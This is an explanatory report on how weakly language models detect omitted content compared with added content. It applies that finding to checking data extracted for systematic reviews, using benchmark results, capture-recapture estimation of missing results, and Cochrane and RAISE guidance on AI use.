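Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall, so a model could not do well by repeating the whole original. Some of the scores, out of 100, are below.

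| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

The three models that Fu and colleagues tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code when finding inserted lines, but far lower when finding missing ones. Letting Gemini and Claude reason before answering raised their average score from about 65 to about 70. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may do poorly on forms with only one or two omissions.

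Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate one part of a text to another, because a gap contains nothing to attend to. When they put a visible marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the markers also showed where the lines were missing. Marking the unused passages of a study report would give a checker similar help, although most of the marked passages would not contain omitted data.

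AbsenceBench is in some ways a poor guide to extraction in late 2026. It tested models from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have since appeared. A program that compares two files line by line would also get a perfect score on it, but such a program could not compare a trial report with a form, because the form is not a copy of the report.

A test published in August 2026 comes closer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by researchers at a company that evaluates AI systems, used transcripts of medical consultations and the notes written from them. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one that either lacked a single fact or contained one they had added or altered. They then asked a model to judge the notes against the transcript, using eight designs.

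The model gave the note with added or altered content the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For missing facts, the range was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. A real checker has no sound copy to compare with, so the researchers also measured how often the model flagged individual notes. The best of the designs that rated notes on a scale flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the sound ones.

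Detection improved when the researchers had the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, instead of asking it whether anything was missing.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Sound notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score from 0 to 10, averaged over eight attempts | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps for listing and checking, flagging only critical facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
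| Listing and checking in one prompt, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

In a further experiment, giving the model a ready-made list of facts but still asking for one overall score produced about a third of the gain. The rest came from requiring a separate "present" or "absent" answer for each fact. Although this result comes from machines, it is a reason to have human checkers answer for each line of their list too.

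Even the best method misses many omissions. If half of a team's forms had an omission and the method performed as well on them as it did on the clinical notes, a form it did not flag would still have a 40% chance of containing an omission. The method caught only 4 of the 57 omissions where the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. *One note in three* reports that neither of the listing methods was usable on real notes from commercial products until the researchers set new thresholds.

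Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found the same weakness in models that reviewed answer keys (lists of acceptable answers). The models caught wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones, but they also flagged correct keys. After subtracting these false alarms, the ratio falls to about three to one (30 percentage points compared with 9), and the figure for missing answers is not clearly above zero.

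People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that physicians who edited AI-drafted replies to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but this result suggests that tests of models are a poor guide to how well human checkers find omissions.

In one study, *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, a model reviewed data that people had extracted and proposed 38 extra passages for the key findings. The researchers judged that eight might add something. Most of the rest repeated what was already there, but four did not belong, and some of those came from other papers. The study can't give a detection rate because nobody knew how many findings were missing. It does show that a person has to review a model's suggestions before adding them to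 the form.

### Why two models may miss the same result

Two models can omit the same result because they received the same incomplete set of files, the same badly converted table or the same vague prompt. Similar training may also lead them to overlook the same kinds of result, and some results are hard to find.

The clearest figures come from screening, where reviewers decide which studies to include. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) describes a review that screened papers with pairs of models from different developers. In a sample containing 38 eligible studies, individual models missed four or five, and the automated consensus missed four. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, a model that missed four studies and one that missed five would have missed only about 0.5 of the same studies on average (4 × 5 / 38). The sample is small, and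 because only one person decided which studies were eligible, some of the apparent misses may be that person's errors.

The same review compared two models' decisions about whether each paper contained certain items. The models agreed on 90.5% of almost 16,000 decisions. This shows that they were consistent with each other, but the agreements could include items that both models overlooked.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of screening decisions, two by people and the others by language models. Of 316 eligible records, seven appeared in only one set, each time a human one. A person may therefore add more as a second reader than another model would, at least for screening. These data cannot show how many eligible records all nine sets missed.

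### Estimating what both lists lack

If two extractors work independently, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many results neither found. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. *No one data source captures all* uses the method to estimate how many maternal deaths in an Indonesian province were missing from both of two data sources.

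Suppose the machine finds 40 results in a trial report, and a person who has not seen the machine's form finds 36. They share 32. The person therefore found 32 of the machine's 40 results, or 80%. If they were equally good at finding all the others, their 36 results are 80% of the total, so

estimated total = 40 × 36 / 32 = 45

The two lists together contain 40 + 36 − 32 = 44 different results, so if the total is about 45, about one is missing from both. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* sets out Chapman's version of the formula, which researchers often use when numbers are small. This version adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives 41 × 37 / 33 − 1, or almost exactly 45 again.

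The estimate for a single report has a standard error of about 1.1 results, so the combined list could be complete or could lack two or three results. Pooling many reports would reduce this uncertainty but wouldn't correct errors in the method's assumptions.

*Completeness and accuracy of crash outcome data in a cohort of cyclists* lists those assumptions. The population must stay the same, marks must be reliable, the two samples must be independent, and every member must be equally likely to appear in a given sample. In extraction, marks are reliable if the team can tell when two entries describe the same result. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail.

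| Situation | Machine | Person | Shared | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches of everything | 40 | 36 | 32 | 45 | 45 |
| Neither opened a supplement with 15 more results | 40 | 36 | 32 | 45 | 60 |
| The person started from the machine's form and added four results | 40 | 44 | 40 | 44 | 45 |

If both skipped the same supplement, the counts would not change, so the team could not detect the mistake from the two lists. The team would conclude that one result is missing when 16 are, and that the machine found 89% of the results when it actually found 67%.

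An ordinary check of a pre-filled form can't produce a useful estimate either. The person's list contains everything on the machine's list, so the formula always gives zero for the number of items missing from both. To get a useful one, the person has to work from a blank form.

Results that are hard for everyone to find cause a similar error. Imagine a report with 40 easy results, of which each extractor finds 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which each finds 20%. Even if they work independently, the expected estimate is about 48 when the true total is 60. About 13 results would be missing from both lists, and the formula would put the number at one or two. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. A high number is a good reason to search again, but a low one is weak evidence that the data are complete. (Invented results on either list can push the estimate up, so the team should remove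 them first.)

With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some kinds of dependence, but the estimate then depends on the model they choose. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how Rücker and colleagues estimated the number of articles that two systematic reviews had missed. Two statistical models gave estimates of 82 and 127 missing articles for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other.

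### What official guidance requires

Cochrane's rules on data extraction are strict but barely address omissions. Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* makes it mandatory for at least two people to extract outcome data independently. For study characteristics, this is only "highly desirable". Having one person check a form filled in by a model does not meet the rule for outcomes. Following the rule would expose many omissions, although Cochrane justifies it as a way to reduce mistakes and bias in general. Cochrane also requires reviewers to compare the effects in the review with those in the original studies. This can reveal a wrong number or a reversed result, but not an outcome missing from the review.

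The handbook chapter by Li, Higgins and Deeks dates from October 2019, before reviewers had large language models. It recommends no particular tool for automatic extraction and suggests that such tools might first be used to check people's work. It also advises teams to keep a copy of the data as first extracted, separate from the agreed version. If teams also kept the machine's original extraction, they could count how many of its omissions their checkers had found.

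In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all produce or support evidence reviews, published a joint statement on AI. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows reviewers to use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. Reviewers remain responsible for the result, must use AI with human oversight, and must report its use in data extraction, including any steps they took to verify the output.

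Flemyng and colleagues warn about fabricated output and hallucinations. They also discuss the risk of missing relevant studies during screening, but not of missing results within a study. A team could follow their statement by having a person verify every value the tool displays, without searching for values the tool missed.

The statement builds on RAISE, a set of recommendations for the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis. In an April 2026 presentation, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair distinguish verification, checking that particular outputs are correct, from validation, testing whether a tool performs well enough for a particular review. They say data extraction needs validation within the review. They expect performance to vary between types of data, and say people often have to examine errors by hand to determine their type and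 severity.

RAISE seems to address omissions. According to *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide from Nested Knowledge, which sells review software, RAISE recommends that people check a model's output for both hallucinations and missing data. Teams still have to decide how to look for missing data and how much of it they can tolerate. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has not agreed on what level of performance is good enough. A single accuracy threshold would not be sufficient, because a tool could meet it while leaving out most of the data on harms.
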